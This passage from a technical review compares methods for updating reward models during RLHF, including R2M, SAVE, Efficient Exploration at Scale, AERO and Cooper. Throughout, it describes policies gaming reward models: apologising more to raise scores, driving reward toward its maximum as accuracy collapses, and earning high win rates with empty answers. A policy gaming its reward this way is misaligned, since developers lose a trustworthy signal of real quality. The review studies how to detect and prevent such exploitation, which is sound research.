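| Fixed, after extra training on labelled pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward head alone updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without training the new module | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M was the best method on both tasks. Its dialogue answers averaged 2,011 characters, compared with 2,186 for the fixed reward model, so the gain did not come from longer answers. With GRPO in place of RLOO, the dialogue result rose from 29.5% to 35.6%.

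The summarisation baselines are harder to interpret. The win rate fell by eight points after extra training on labelled pairs, which should not make a reward model much worse. The only pairs the paper describes using for this training are dialogue examples from UltraFeedback. If the summarisation model was also trained on them, the drop would be unsurprising. Updating only the head helped on dialogue but hurt summaries by about as much, so training fewer parameters does not make self-labelling safe.

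The researchers also tested the reward model on 1,024 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. The original model matched the dataset's label 72.3% of the time. Adding the untrained module lowered this to 68.3% with hidden states from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and 69.2% with those from Llama 3. After the R2M run, accuracy rose to 77.4% and 78.6%, respectively. Sampling error on a test of this size is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

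This is the best evidence that R2M taught the reward model something, but it doesn't show that the reward model kept up with a changing policy, because the test pairs contain other models' answers from a fixed dataset, not the policy's latest ones. The dialogue run also lasted only 100 steps (51,200 answers, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step), and a fixed reward model is usually still tolerable after about that many. A run of several thousand steps, with independent judgements throughout, would be a much better test of whether R2M prevents overoptimisation.

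### Learning from its own rankings

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* illustrates overoptimisation with an example that is awkward for R2M. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this by apologising more and more, until training collapsed.

Suppose the same error occurs in R2M. In a group of eight answers, one that apologises scores 2.0 and a plain one scores 1.0, so R2M labels the apologetic answer as preferred. If the gap between the scores is $\Delta$, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes them apart with a strength of $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.27 here. The push weakens as the gap grows but never changes direction, because R2M always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred. A human labeller would probably have chosen the plain answer, which would reverse the push.

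The general problem is well known in self-training, where a model learns from labels it has assigned to unlabelled data. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, note that training a model on all of its own labels does not improve its performance. The R2M researchers likewise attribute the weak results of updating only the head to its training labels, which come from the original reward model's scores.

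They answer that R2M's labels do contain new information, because R2M ranks the answers again with the policy's hidden states included. They show that these states are related to preference. Among 100 preferred and 100 rejected answers from UltraFeedback, hidden states in Llama 3 8B were more similar between answers with the same label than between answers with different labels, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They also sorted answers by hand into those that exploited the reward model and normal ones. On a scale where identical states score 1, the average similarity was 0.67 among the exploits, 0.75 among the normal answers, and 0.45 between the two kinds.

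So the hidden states could help a reward model recognise an exploit, but they don't show that the exploit is bad. Even if the responses form two clearly separated clusters, the separation doesn't show which cluster to reward. A few human labels could determine that. R2M instead uses the original reward model's scores, which are higher for apologies in the example.

The paper's theorem has the same gap. It bounds the average error of the fixed reward model and of R2M as follows:

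$$\epsilon_{\text{fixed}}\le C + L\,\Delta D,\qquad \epsilon_{\text{R2M}}\le \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C + L\,\Delta D$$

$C$ and $L$ are constants, $\Delta D$ measures distribution shift, and $\gamma$ measures how closely R2M's combined hidden state matches an ideal one, from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first term shrinks by 29%. The distribution-shift term is the same in both bounds. But the theorem assumes that $\gamma$ is above zero, and doesn't show that training on self-made labels would make it positive.

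To test whether the hidden states matter, the researchers replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance. The win rate on dialogue fell from 34.5% to 25.4%, so their content clearly matters. But noise is a weak comparison, because mixing it into a working reward model does harm by itself, and the win rate with noise was three points below the fixed reward model's. The published ablations don't include a more informative comparison, which would use hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy. If those worked as well as the current policy's, the benefit would come from having a second language model read the answer, and the reward model wouldn't need to follow the policy's changes.

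The self-made preference pairs account for only part of the gain. The win rate was 31.5% without the Bradley-Terry term and 32.3% without the entropy term, both above the 28.4% achieved with the fixed reward model.

The researchers also address the worry that the entropy term might exaggerate meaningless differences. They argue that if two answers are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the term pushes in each direction equally often and has no effect on average. This is reasonable for random noise, but a preference for apologies is a systematic error that favours the same kind of answer every time. Unlike noise, such an error can turn the gains from training into losses. Self-labelling may well reduce noise, which would explain R2M's better results over 100 steps, but it cannot find the errors that a policy would exploit in a longer run.

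### When self-training works

Labels the reward model makes itself can still be useful if most of them are right. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group usually differ more in quality than two random answers, so the model is more likely to rank them correctly. By training on these easier pairs, it may learn patterns that help it rank answers that are closer in quality.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used the same rule in *West-of-N*, two years before R2M. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. They prove that if the existing reward model's predicted probabilities are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the label on such a pair is correct with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$ as the number of samples grows. An error of at most 0.1 would guarantee at least 80% correct labels. The guarantee fails once the policy finds an exploit,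 because the reward model may then assign a probability near 1 to the wrong label.

Their method improved the reward model's accuracy by up to about 2.3%, compared with roughly 1% from doubling the amount of human data. Unlike R2M, it trained on an equal mixture of self-made and existing preference labels. It also sampled from a policy that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and so had not learned to exploit a reward model.

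He et al. likewise kept the original labels in every round, and added the model's own labels only when it was at least 80% confident in them. Starting from one-sixteenth of the available labels, a Llama 3 8B reward model improved from 68.8% to 84.2% in three rounds on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. When trained on all the labels, it reached 86.2%.

He and colleagues also trained PairRM, a much smaller existing reward model, only on its own labels. Its average rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, so a reward model can improve without new outside information. Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. On the difficult chat questions, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. He and colleagues point out that the ordinary chat questions tend to favour longer answers and the difficult ones simpler answers. PairRM already did well on the ordinary questions, so training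 on its most confident judgements may have strengthened a preference for length. Even though the average rose, a developer would have needed labelled test questions to discover which abilities had improved and which had got worse.

Other self-training methods guard against accumulating mistakes, which *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes as a main challenge of the approach. *ConsistRM* (2026) checks each new label against the average of those from earlier rounds, though this would not catch a mistake the model makes every time. *PerSPL* (2026) uses only real labelled comparisons to calibrate its confidence, and restarts the reward model from random parameters before each round. R2M, by contrast, carries its parameters forward and uses no more labelled data during the run.

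### Dividing answers into good and bad

*The Flip Side of RLHF* tries to make self-made labels more reliable with a method called SAVE. SAVE also adds little to the reward model, but training changes the whole language model as well as the new layers, so it is not a partial update in R2M's sense. SAVE limits those changes by using a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ for the language model and reward head, a hundredth of the value head's rate.

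SAVE's dividing line between good and bad answers is $V$, the value head's prediction of the average score for the prompt. Answers that score above it form a good set $G^+$, those below it form a bad set $G^-$, and SAVE skips prompts for which either set is empty. The loss on the reward $R$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal L_+ = -\frac{1}{|G^+|}\sum_{y\in G^+}\log\frac{e^{R(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in G^+}e^{R(y')}},\qquad \mathcal L_- = -\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y\in G^-}e^{R(y)}}$$

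If each set contains one answer, these are Bradley-Terry losses in which the good answer beats $V$ and $V$ beats the bad answer. SAVE differs from R2M when several answers are good. In one of the paper's examples, the policy had to name a passage's topic, and two of its answers were "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". The reward model scored them 7.469 and 7.719, and $V$ was 5.375. If these were the lowest and highest scores in the group, R2M's rule would train the reward model to prefer the second, although both are correct. SAVE puts both in the good set. As long as the group also contains a bad answer, $\mathcal L_+$ pulls the two scores closer.

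SAVE also excludes answers that score close to $V$, where the label is least reliable. At first, an answer has to score at least 1.1 points above or below $V$ to be used. That margin shrinks steadily and, with the published settings, reaches zero halfway through the run, after which SAVE uses every answer.

The researchers started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with an average accuracy of 76.0% on six benchmarks. They trained it for up to 320 steps on answers from two different policies:

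| Training method | Answers from Qwen2.5 3B | Answers from Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest score, Bradley-Terry loss | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAVE with the group's average score as the dividing line | 69.0% | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a policy that doesn't change | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The first row is the most direct test of R2M's labelling rule. Without the policy's hidden states and the entropy term, the reward model learned almost nothing from the rule, as He and colleagues' remark would suggest. The second row shows how sensitive self-labelling can be. Replacing the learned line with the group's average lowered the result by about eight points, perhaps because an average splits a group even when all its answers are equally good.

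SAVE's gains are small but consistent, and its result is slightly above the 76.4% from continued training on existing preference data. About half of the improvement remained when the policy didn't change, so that half can't come from adapting to distribution shift and is better explained as ordinary self-training on new text.

### Do the gains reach the policy?

The same researchers also trained policies, using GRPO, and included R2M in the comparison. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

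| Reward | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| R2M | 17.5% | 52.0% |
| SAVE | 17.9% | 53.3% |
| New policy trained with SAVE's finished reward model | 20.2% | 54.2% |

R2M did much less well here than in its own paper, where it raised Qwen2.5 3B from 22.7% to 25.8% with the same algorithm. Here, the raw win rate with R2M fell from 24.4% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5 3B, though it rose by about 2.5 points for Qwen3 4B. The two papers used different reward models, AI judges and reference answers, so this isn't an exact replication, but it does suggest that R2M's benefit depends on the setup.

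The last row is also surprising, because SAVE is meant to keep a reward model up to date with its policy, yet a new policy trained with the finished reward model generally did better than the policy that had trained alongside it. Ibarz and colleagues found no such advantage for frozen reward models in their Atari games. These language-model runs were short, so the new policy may have benefited from a better reward from its first step and had too little time to exploit its flaws. In that case, a developer could use SAVE to improve a reward model once and then hold it fixed.

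SAVE produced modest gains with a modest increase in resources. Peak memory on each GPU rose from 50 to 62 GB, and training time rose from 26 to 29 hours.

The objection to R2M also applies to SAVE, because both the scores and the dividing line come from the reward model. If apologies score above the line, SAVE labels them good. As the policy apologises more often, the average score rises, the value head raises the line to match, and plain answers are more likely to fall below it. SAVE can avoid creating a false difference between two equally good answers, but it can't detect when a high-scoring answer is bad.

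Its developers argue theoretically that policy training helps by finding answers that the reward model gets wrong. Their proof assumes that the reward model's training loss rises as those errors grow, but the loss can fall as a confident error grows. If an apology is the only answer above the line, and scores far above it, $\mathcal L_+$ is close to zero, so the reward model receives almost no correction. The argument would be much stronger if the loss came from human labels or other outside evidence.

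The evaluations have a similar weakness. In both papers, the trained policies were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and AI judges compared their answers. According to Pace and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so R2M's gain in accuracy on that dataset also reflects greater agreement with an AI. A reward model and an AI judge may share a bias toward confident or neatly formatted answers, and strengthening that bias would then look like progress. *The Flip Side of RLHF* acknowledges that human preference studies would provide stronger evidence.

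Neither paper reports how often people would agree with the self-made labels. Having people check 400 of the pairs that R2M trains on would cost about $270, at the $0.67 per comparison that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated, and would measure agreement to within about four percentage points. A developer could repeat the check several times during a run. If agreement fell while the reward model's confidence rose, the reward model would be learning from its own incorrect labels.

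## Getting more from each preference label

R2M and SAVE avoid the cost of new labels by training the reward model on its own rankings, so they can't correct an exploit that the reward model already scores highly. New labels can correct it, but they cost money, so a developer wants to learn as much as possible from each one. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the reward model continuously and used its uncertainty to decide which answers to send for labelling. In experiments where a simulator supplied all the labels, their policy needed fewer than 20,000 to match one trained on 200,000 with a fixed reward model.

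### One training step

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that Google had pretrained and fine-tuned on example answers. The reward model started from the same network, with a new head. The 200,000 training prompts came from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects.

The simulated rater was another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. It scored two answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into each answer's probability of winning, and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities. An answer with a 0.8 probability of winning still loses one comparison in five, so the labels contain some noise.

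Each training step begins with a batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt. It picks every token from the five most probable ones, which keeps the answers varied.
2. The system selects two of the sixteen answers, and the simulator chooses between them.
3. The reward model takes one gradient step on the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on the labelled pair, and on the answers that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. It then writes sixteen answers to each of 64 new prompts, which get no labels. There it trains on the highest-scoring answer paired with the lowest, and the second-highest paired with the second-lowest.

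So only a quarter of the pairs the policy trains on have labels. The labels mainly improve the reward model, which then supplies the signal for every pair.

The policy uses each pair in both orders. For answer $Y$ compared with answer $Y'$, the basic update is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p_\phi(Y\succ Y'\mid x)-\tfrac12\Big)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(Y\mid x)\;-\;\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

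The first term raises the probability of $Y$ if the reward model gives it a better than even chance of winning, and lowers it otherwise. The second term pulls the policy toward an anchor $\bar\theta$, a moving average of its own parameters:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

If $\eta$ were 0.99, the anchor would move 1% of the way toward the current policy after each step. This limits sudden changes but not the total distance.

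### Choosing which pair to label

In the plain version of the method, the system picks the two answers for labelling at random. Many random pairs waste a label because the answers are nearly identical or the reward model can already predict the winner. The full version looks for pairs where the reward model's prediction is uncertain, which requires estimating that uncertainty.

Asghari and colleagues get this estimate from an ensemble of 100 small scoring heads attached to the reward model. Each head computes a score by adding the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. On answers similar to those in the training data, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so the 100 heads give similar predictions. On unfamiliar answers, it hasn't learned to compensate, so the predictions differ.

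The ensemble adds fewer than 450 million parameters to the reward model, an increase of well under 5%. Even if all of these were trained, they would need about 7 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 144 GB for the rest of the reward model. Training the ensemble's heads does not change the underlying language model. A separate head, trained on the same labels, provides the scores for policy training.

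Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head $Z$ predicts the probability that the first answer would win, and the system sends the simulator the pair with the largest variance:

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[\,p_\phi(Y\succ Y'\mid x,Z)\,\big]$$

The average prediction would be a poor way to choose which pairs to label. If all 100 heads predict 0.5, they all rate the two answers about equally, and the label will be close to random. If 50 heads predict 0.9 and the other 50 predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would be strong evidence against half of the heads.

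In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative, and tells the model not to give reasons. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a choice between them would show at most a preference about wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers.

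The researchers made this example with the ensemble's initial parameters, before it was trained on any labels. At that stage the heads can disagree only because the language model represents the two answers differently, so the rule mostly selects pairs of dissimilar answers. As the ensemble is trained on labels, the rule should also start to skip dissimilar pairs whose winner the ensemble can already predict.

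The same team had tested this rule before and preferred another. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) called the first rule "infomax" and pointed out that it selects comparisons for the information they provide, whether or not that helps to find the best answers. For example, it might use a label to decide which of two bad answers is worse. The rule they preferred, double Thompson sampling, picks two heads at random and compares the answer that each one scores highest, so both answers have some chance of being the best. It matched infomax's performance with fewer labels.

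The 2024 experiments kept the policy fixed and used the reward model only to pick the best of the policy's answers. A policy that is also being trained should gradually stop giving its worst answers, so infomax would waste fewer labels on them. That might explain why the team returned to infomax, but *Efficient Exploration at Scale* doesn't compare the two rules.

### Tanking and the affirmative nudge

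With earlier online algorithms, a policy's win rate over the original model rose for a while and then fell, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer can keep a checkpoint from before the fall, or delay the fall by lowering the learning rate. The researchers got higher win rates than with either of these remedies by adding a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to each reinforcement signal.

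Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 0.6 probability of beating another, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The researchers don't publish their value of $\epsilon$, so 0.05 is only for illustration.

| | Likely winner | Likely loser |
|---|---|---|
| Signal without the nudge | 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.10 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 |
| Signal with the nudge | +0.15 | −0.05 |

The policy still learns to favour the better answer, but the push away from the worse one is only half as strong. If one answer's predicted chance of winning is 0.52, its signal is +0.07 and the other answer's is +0.03, so training reinforces both. Training discourages an answer only when its predicted chance of winning is below 0.45.

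The paper shows that the nudge prevents tanking but doesn't explain why. In the simplest theory, a policy trains on a random sample of its own answers, and adding the same constant to every signal, as the nudge does, shouldn't change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't. That theory doesn't quite apply here, because the policy chooses from only its five most probable tokens at each point and trains mostly on answers with extreme scores.

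One plausible explanation is that a negative signal lowers the probability of one answer without controlling where that probability goes. Some of it may go to text that the policy never sampled and the reward model never scored. A positive constant would counteract this by favouring text that the policy already produces. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with DPO, whose loss can lower the probability of even the preferred answer. One variant adds a term to prevent this.

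If this explanation is right, too large a constant would reinforce almost anything the policy writes. A developer would need to find a suitable value for each model, with no published starting point. It's also unclear whether tanking is related to the changing reward, because the researchers don't report trying the nudge with a fixed reward model.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

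With 20,000 labels, the full method (continuous updates, the nudge and uncertainty-guided labelling) reached a win rate that the fixed-reward baseline needed more than 200,000 labels to match. Periodic retraining and continuous training with random pairs also beat the baseline, but by less. The researchers plot those results without stating how many times fewer labels either approach needed, so the tenfold figure applies only to the full method.

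Some of that gain may have little to do with updating the reward model. The baseline's policy trained on one random pair of answers per prompt, without the nudge, while the continuous method's policy trained largely on the best and worst of sixteen answers and saw twice as many prompts for each batch of labels. A developer could make most of those changes while keeping the reward model fixed. The researchers did tune each method separately by trial and error, so they didn't simply neglect the baseline.

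They also project that the full method would match the baseline's performance on one billion labels with only one million, a thousandfold gain. This figure is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are different for each method. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of labels that the baseline would need:

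$$n_{\text{fixed}} = a_{\text{fixed}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{full}}}{a_{\text{full}}}\right)^{b_{\text{full}}/b_{\text{fixed}}}$$

The gain therefore grows as a power of $n_{\text{full}}$, and the ratio of the two exponents determines how fast. The ratio must be about 2.2 for the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at one million. A ratio of 1.9 would give a gain of about 340 at one million labels, and a ratio of 2.4 would give about 2,400. A modest error in either fitted exponent can therefore change the thousandfold estimate by a factor of two to three.

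The projection also extends far beyond the data. One million labels is five times the number of training prompts, and one billion is 5,000 times the size of the largest baseline run. The formula assumes that both methods eventually approach a win rate of 100%. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that labels on the starting policy's answers can never lead to the best policy. If so, the baseline's curve levels off and the gain has no upper limit. If the continuous method levels off first, the gain could shrink.

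The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, is about right to describe the improvement within the simulator as solid, and the same scaling as doubtful with real annotators, other prompts or stronger models.

### From the simulator to a laboratory

The simulator answers immediately, whereas people take minutes or longer. This delay would slow training and make it harder to choose good pairs. While thousands of comparisons are unanswered, the ensemble can't take their results into account, so it may keep selecting pairs that test something people are already judging.

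Simulated choices may also be easier to learn than human ones. The simulator is a much larger language model than the policy, and the researchers chose it partly so that its preferences would be too complex for the smaller model to copy easily. But its choices still follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and its mistakes are independent random draws. Real labelers get tired, and Scale AI found that some choose the longest answer without reading. An ensemble trained on such labels could become confident in wrong predictions, and the system would then stop requesting labels for those comparisons.

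The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so any exploit it rewards would count as an improvement. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model designed for safety, and used Beaver-7B again to measure the win rate. After 500 steps, the win rate had risen above 70%, but all sixteen answers they inspected were empty.

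Nothing suggests that Asghari and colleagues' policy collapsed like this. In one published sample, it correctly solves a word problem about walking speed that the baseline's policy gets wrong because of an algebra mistake. Their simulator is also much larger than Beaver-7B and judges answers on a broad range of subjects. A smaller exploit could still have gone unnoticed, and a second judge not used in training would have been a simple way to check for one.

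Other laboratories can't easily run that check. The researchers say they didn't intend to provide enough detail to reproduce their results, and their prompts come from a private collection. No one appears to have replicated the results independently.

The savings in computation are much smaller than the savings in labels. Training uses a tenth as many labels as the baseline but generates only about a fifth fewer answers. The policy generates 32 answers for each label, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. By the paper's description, the baseline generates about 800,000, half for labelling and half for policy training.

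At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, avoiding 180,000 labels would save about $121,000 with human labelers but only about $11,000 with GPT-4. The method would be most valuable with human labels, especially from well-paid experts, but the experiments didn't use any.

### Other tests of choosing labels

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, choose which prompts deserve a label, an extension that Asghari and colleagues had suggested. Their policy writes twenty answers to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for its favourite. If a fraction $\hat p_j$ of the members vote for answer $j$, the disagreement is

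$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

The disagreement score is zero when the ensemble's vote is unanimous and 0.69 when its members split evenly between two answers. AERO requests outside labels for the prompts with high disagreement. For the rest, the ensemble labels a pair itself, and AERO uses those labels to train only the policy. Singhal and colleagues don't train the ensemble on its own labels because that would gradually corrupt it, which is also the objection to R2M and SAVE.

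In tests on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B trained by DPO, AERO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.4% with 18,300 labels. SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble, needed 27,300 labels for the same result, and ordinary online DPO reached 40.5% with 38,400. On a smaller Llama model, choosing the same share of prompts at random worked less well, so the ensemble's disagreement does help choose which prompts to label. The saving of about a third over SEA is far below tenfold, but SEA is a much stronger baseline than a fixed reward model. The labels again came from a reward model, this time one without random noise.

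Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the infomax rule more directly and got much less encouraging results. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models, used an ensemble to choose two of the answers, and had an AI judge label them. They then trained new reward models on the resulting datasets and used the same data to fine-tune policies with DPO. The table gives each model's improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

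| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The researchers developed the last two methods, which look for pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. Infomax was clearly worse than random selection for training policies. For reward models, it was 0.019 better, just under the 0.02 that the researchers treat as a meaningful difference.

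The poor result for policies doesn't necessarily contradict Asghari and colleagues' *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so it benefits from a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one, which the pairs chosen by infomax lack. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the uncertain pairs mainly train the reward model, and most of the pairs that train the policy have this contrast.

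The reward-model result is harder to reconcile with a large gain from infomax. The discrepancy may be partly due to where the answers came from. Two random answers from 30 different models are usually quite different, whereas sixteen answers from one policy can include near-copies such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a rule that avoids near-copies can help more. If this explanation is right, uncertainty-guided labelling should become more useful as reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike.

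Choosing pairs can also take a lot of time. Oh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, then picks pairs with a large difference in implied reward. With labels from Skywork's reward model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy reached a win rate on harmlessness of 61.5% with this method and 60.9% with random pairs. With labels from GPT-5-mini, the win rates were 66.4% with the method and 85.1% with random pairs. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the method and 9 seconds with random selection.

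The method did help with the fragile 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by preventing some runs from losing general abilities. The method doesn't use an ensemble, so these results are weak evidence about infomax itself. But they do show that a developer should compare any selection rule with random pairs before spending extra computation on it.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, a 2022 paper, also found no significant improvement from using an ensemble to select real human comparisons of summaries, including by the same variance rule. In tests on synthetic data, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates correlated only weakly with model error, even in the best case. The researchers considered this the likely reason for the lack of improvement.

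Asghari and colleagues' ensemble has a different design and uses a much newer language model, so it may estimate uncertainty better. A laboratory could test this without building a continuous system. It could have people label 20,000 random pairs and 20,000 high-variance pairs from the same policy, train a reward model on each set, and compare how accurately the two models predict further human choices. At $0.67 per comparison, the training labels would cost about $27,000.

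## Updating from checkable answers, AI judges and changing penalties

Choosing comparisons carefully reduces the number of labels a developer needs, but a person or an AI judge still has to supply each one. On prompts with verifiable rewards, a program can check the answers instead. Three methods from 2025 use such checks to keep training a reward model during the run. A fourth, from October 2026, leaves the reward model fixed while a language model writes penalties for unwanted behaviors that the policy learns. These methods use evidence from outside the reward model, whereas R2M and SAVE train a reward model on its own rankings.

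Prompts with checkable answers least need a reward model, as DeepSeek showed by using rules for R1. Training a reward model on these answers is worthwhile only if it improves on the rule or helps with prompts that no rule covers.

### Cooper: learning from answers that a rule accepts

Rule-based checkers make mistakes even in mathematics. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. Half of the 1,098 solutions in the test were correct. Math-Verify accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct, but it rejected 204 other correct solutions, often because they presented the answer in an unusual format. Its acceptances were therefore much more reliable than its rejections, about 28% of which were wrong.

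To recognise answers in more formats, the researchers trained VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input. They collected solutions from eleven language models for its training data and kept only the 58,700 on which Math-Verify and an AI judge agreed. VerifyRM classified 89.4% of the test solutions correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

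Cooper then trains the policy and VerifyRM together:

1. The policy writes sixteen solutions to a problem, and VerifyRM scores them.
2. GRPO updates the policy using these scores.
3. Math-Verify checks the sixteen solutions, and the system picks one of the accepted ones at random.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the rewritten version, the assistant tries again.
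5. VerifyRM takes a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss, with the original solution as the preferred answer and the rewritten one as the rejected answer. If the system has no valid pair for a problem, it skips this update.

The researchers trained two small policies on 10,000 problems. The table shows their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
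|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated by Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper reports an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, which doesn't match the five scores it lists, and 54.9% for Qwen before training.

With the fixed VerifyRM, accuracy on one benchmark began to collapse around step 120, while the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum. With Cooper, which updates the reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. This is strong evidence that updating a learned reward model can prevent this collapse. But Cooper scored only half a point higher than the rule alone, and the paper gives one result for each method, so chance could explain that gap. The experiment is therefore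 weak evidence that a developer with a good rule needs a learned reward model.

VerifyRM's accuracy on the test solutions stayed near 89.7% throughout the run, so the updates didn't damage it. The test solutions never change, so this accuracy doesn't measure how well VerifyRM judged the policy's latest answers.

Cooper also never uses the policy's own bad answers as rejected examples. If the policy produces nonsense that VerifyRM scores highly, Math-Verify will reject it, but VerifyRM won't train on it. VerifyRM can only be corrected indirectly, by pairs that train it to check the final answer. Training on everything that Math-Verify rejects would mislabel many correct solutions. An AI judge might make fewer of these mistakes. In the same test, the judge Qwen3-4B rejected 497 solutions, of which only six were correct.

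Hong and colleagues list Cooper's dependence on an external assistant model as a limitation they want to remove. They used a copy of the starting policy as the assistant, so Cooper doesn't seem to need a stronger model, at least for turning a correct solution into an incorrect one. They also acknowledge that Cooper needs a checking tool for each subject and more computation than training the policy alone.

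### PRIME: step-level rewards from final answers

A rule that checks only the final answer doesn't show which steps of a long solution were good. A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, scores each step separately. Training one normally requires labels for individual steps, or about ten times as many rollouts to estimate them, so updating it during a run takes a great deal of labeling or compute.

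Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid step labels with a method called PRIME. Their reward model is an ordinary language model $\pi_\phi$, and it scores each token by comparing its own probability for that token with a reference model's:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})},\qquad r_\phi(y)=\sum_t r_\phi(y_t)$$

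Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, 0.05 in the experiments. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token's reward is about 0.035. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is about −0.069.

Training uses only the final result $o$, which is 1 for a correct mathematics answer and 0 for a wrong one. For code, $o$ is the share of tests passed. The loss is

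$$\mathcal L = -\,o\log\sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

This raises the total score of correct answers and lowers the total score of wrong ones. Across many answers, tokens that appear mostly in correct solutions gain probability and so earn positive rewards. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step-level labels brought no further improvement.

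At each training step, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts. A rule checks the answers, and the reward model scores their tokens and trains on the results. The policy then learns from both the token scores and the rule. The system needs no labels beyond those the policy already uses, but it requires training a second network as large as the policy, which had 7 billion parameters in these experiments.

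After 240 steps, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained with the rule alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. With three other reinforcement-learning algorithms, the gain was 1.7 to 3.6 points. These comparisons show that token-level rewards help, but they don't isolate the benefit of updating the reward model.

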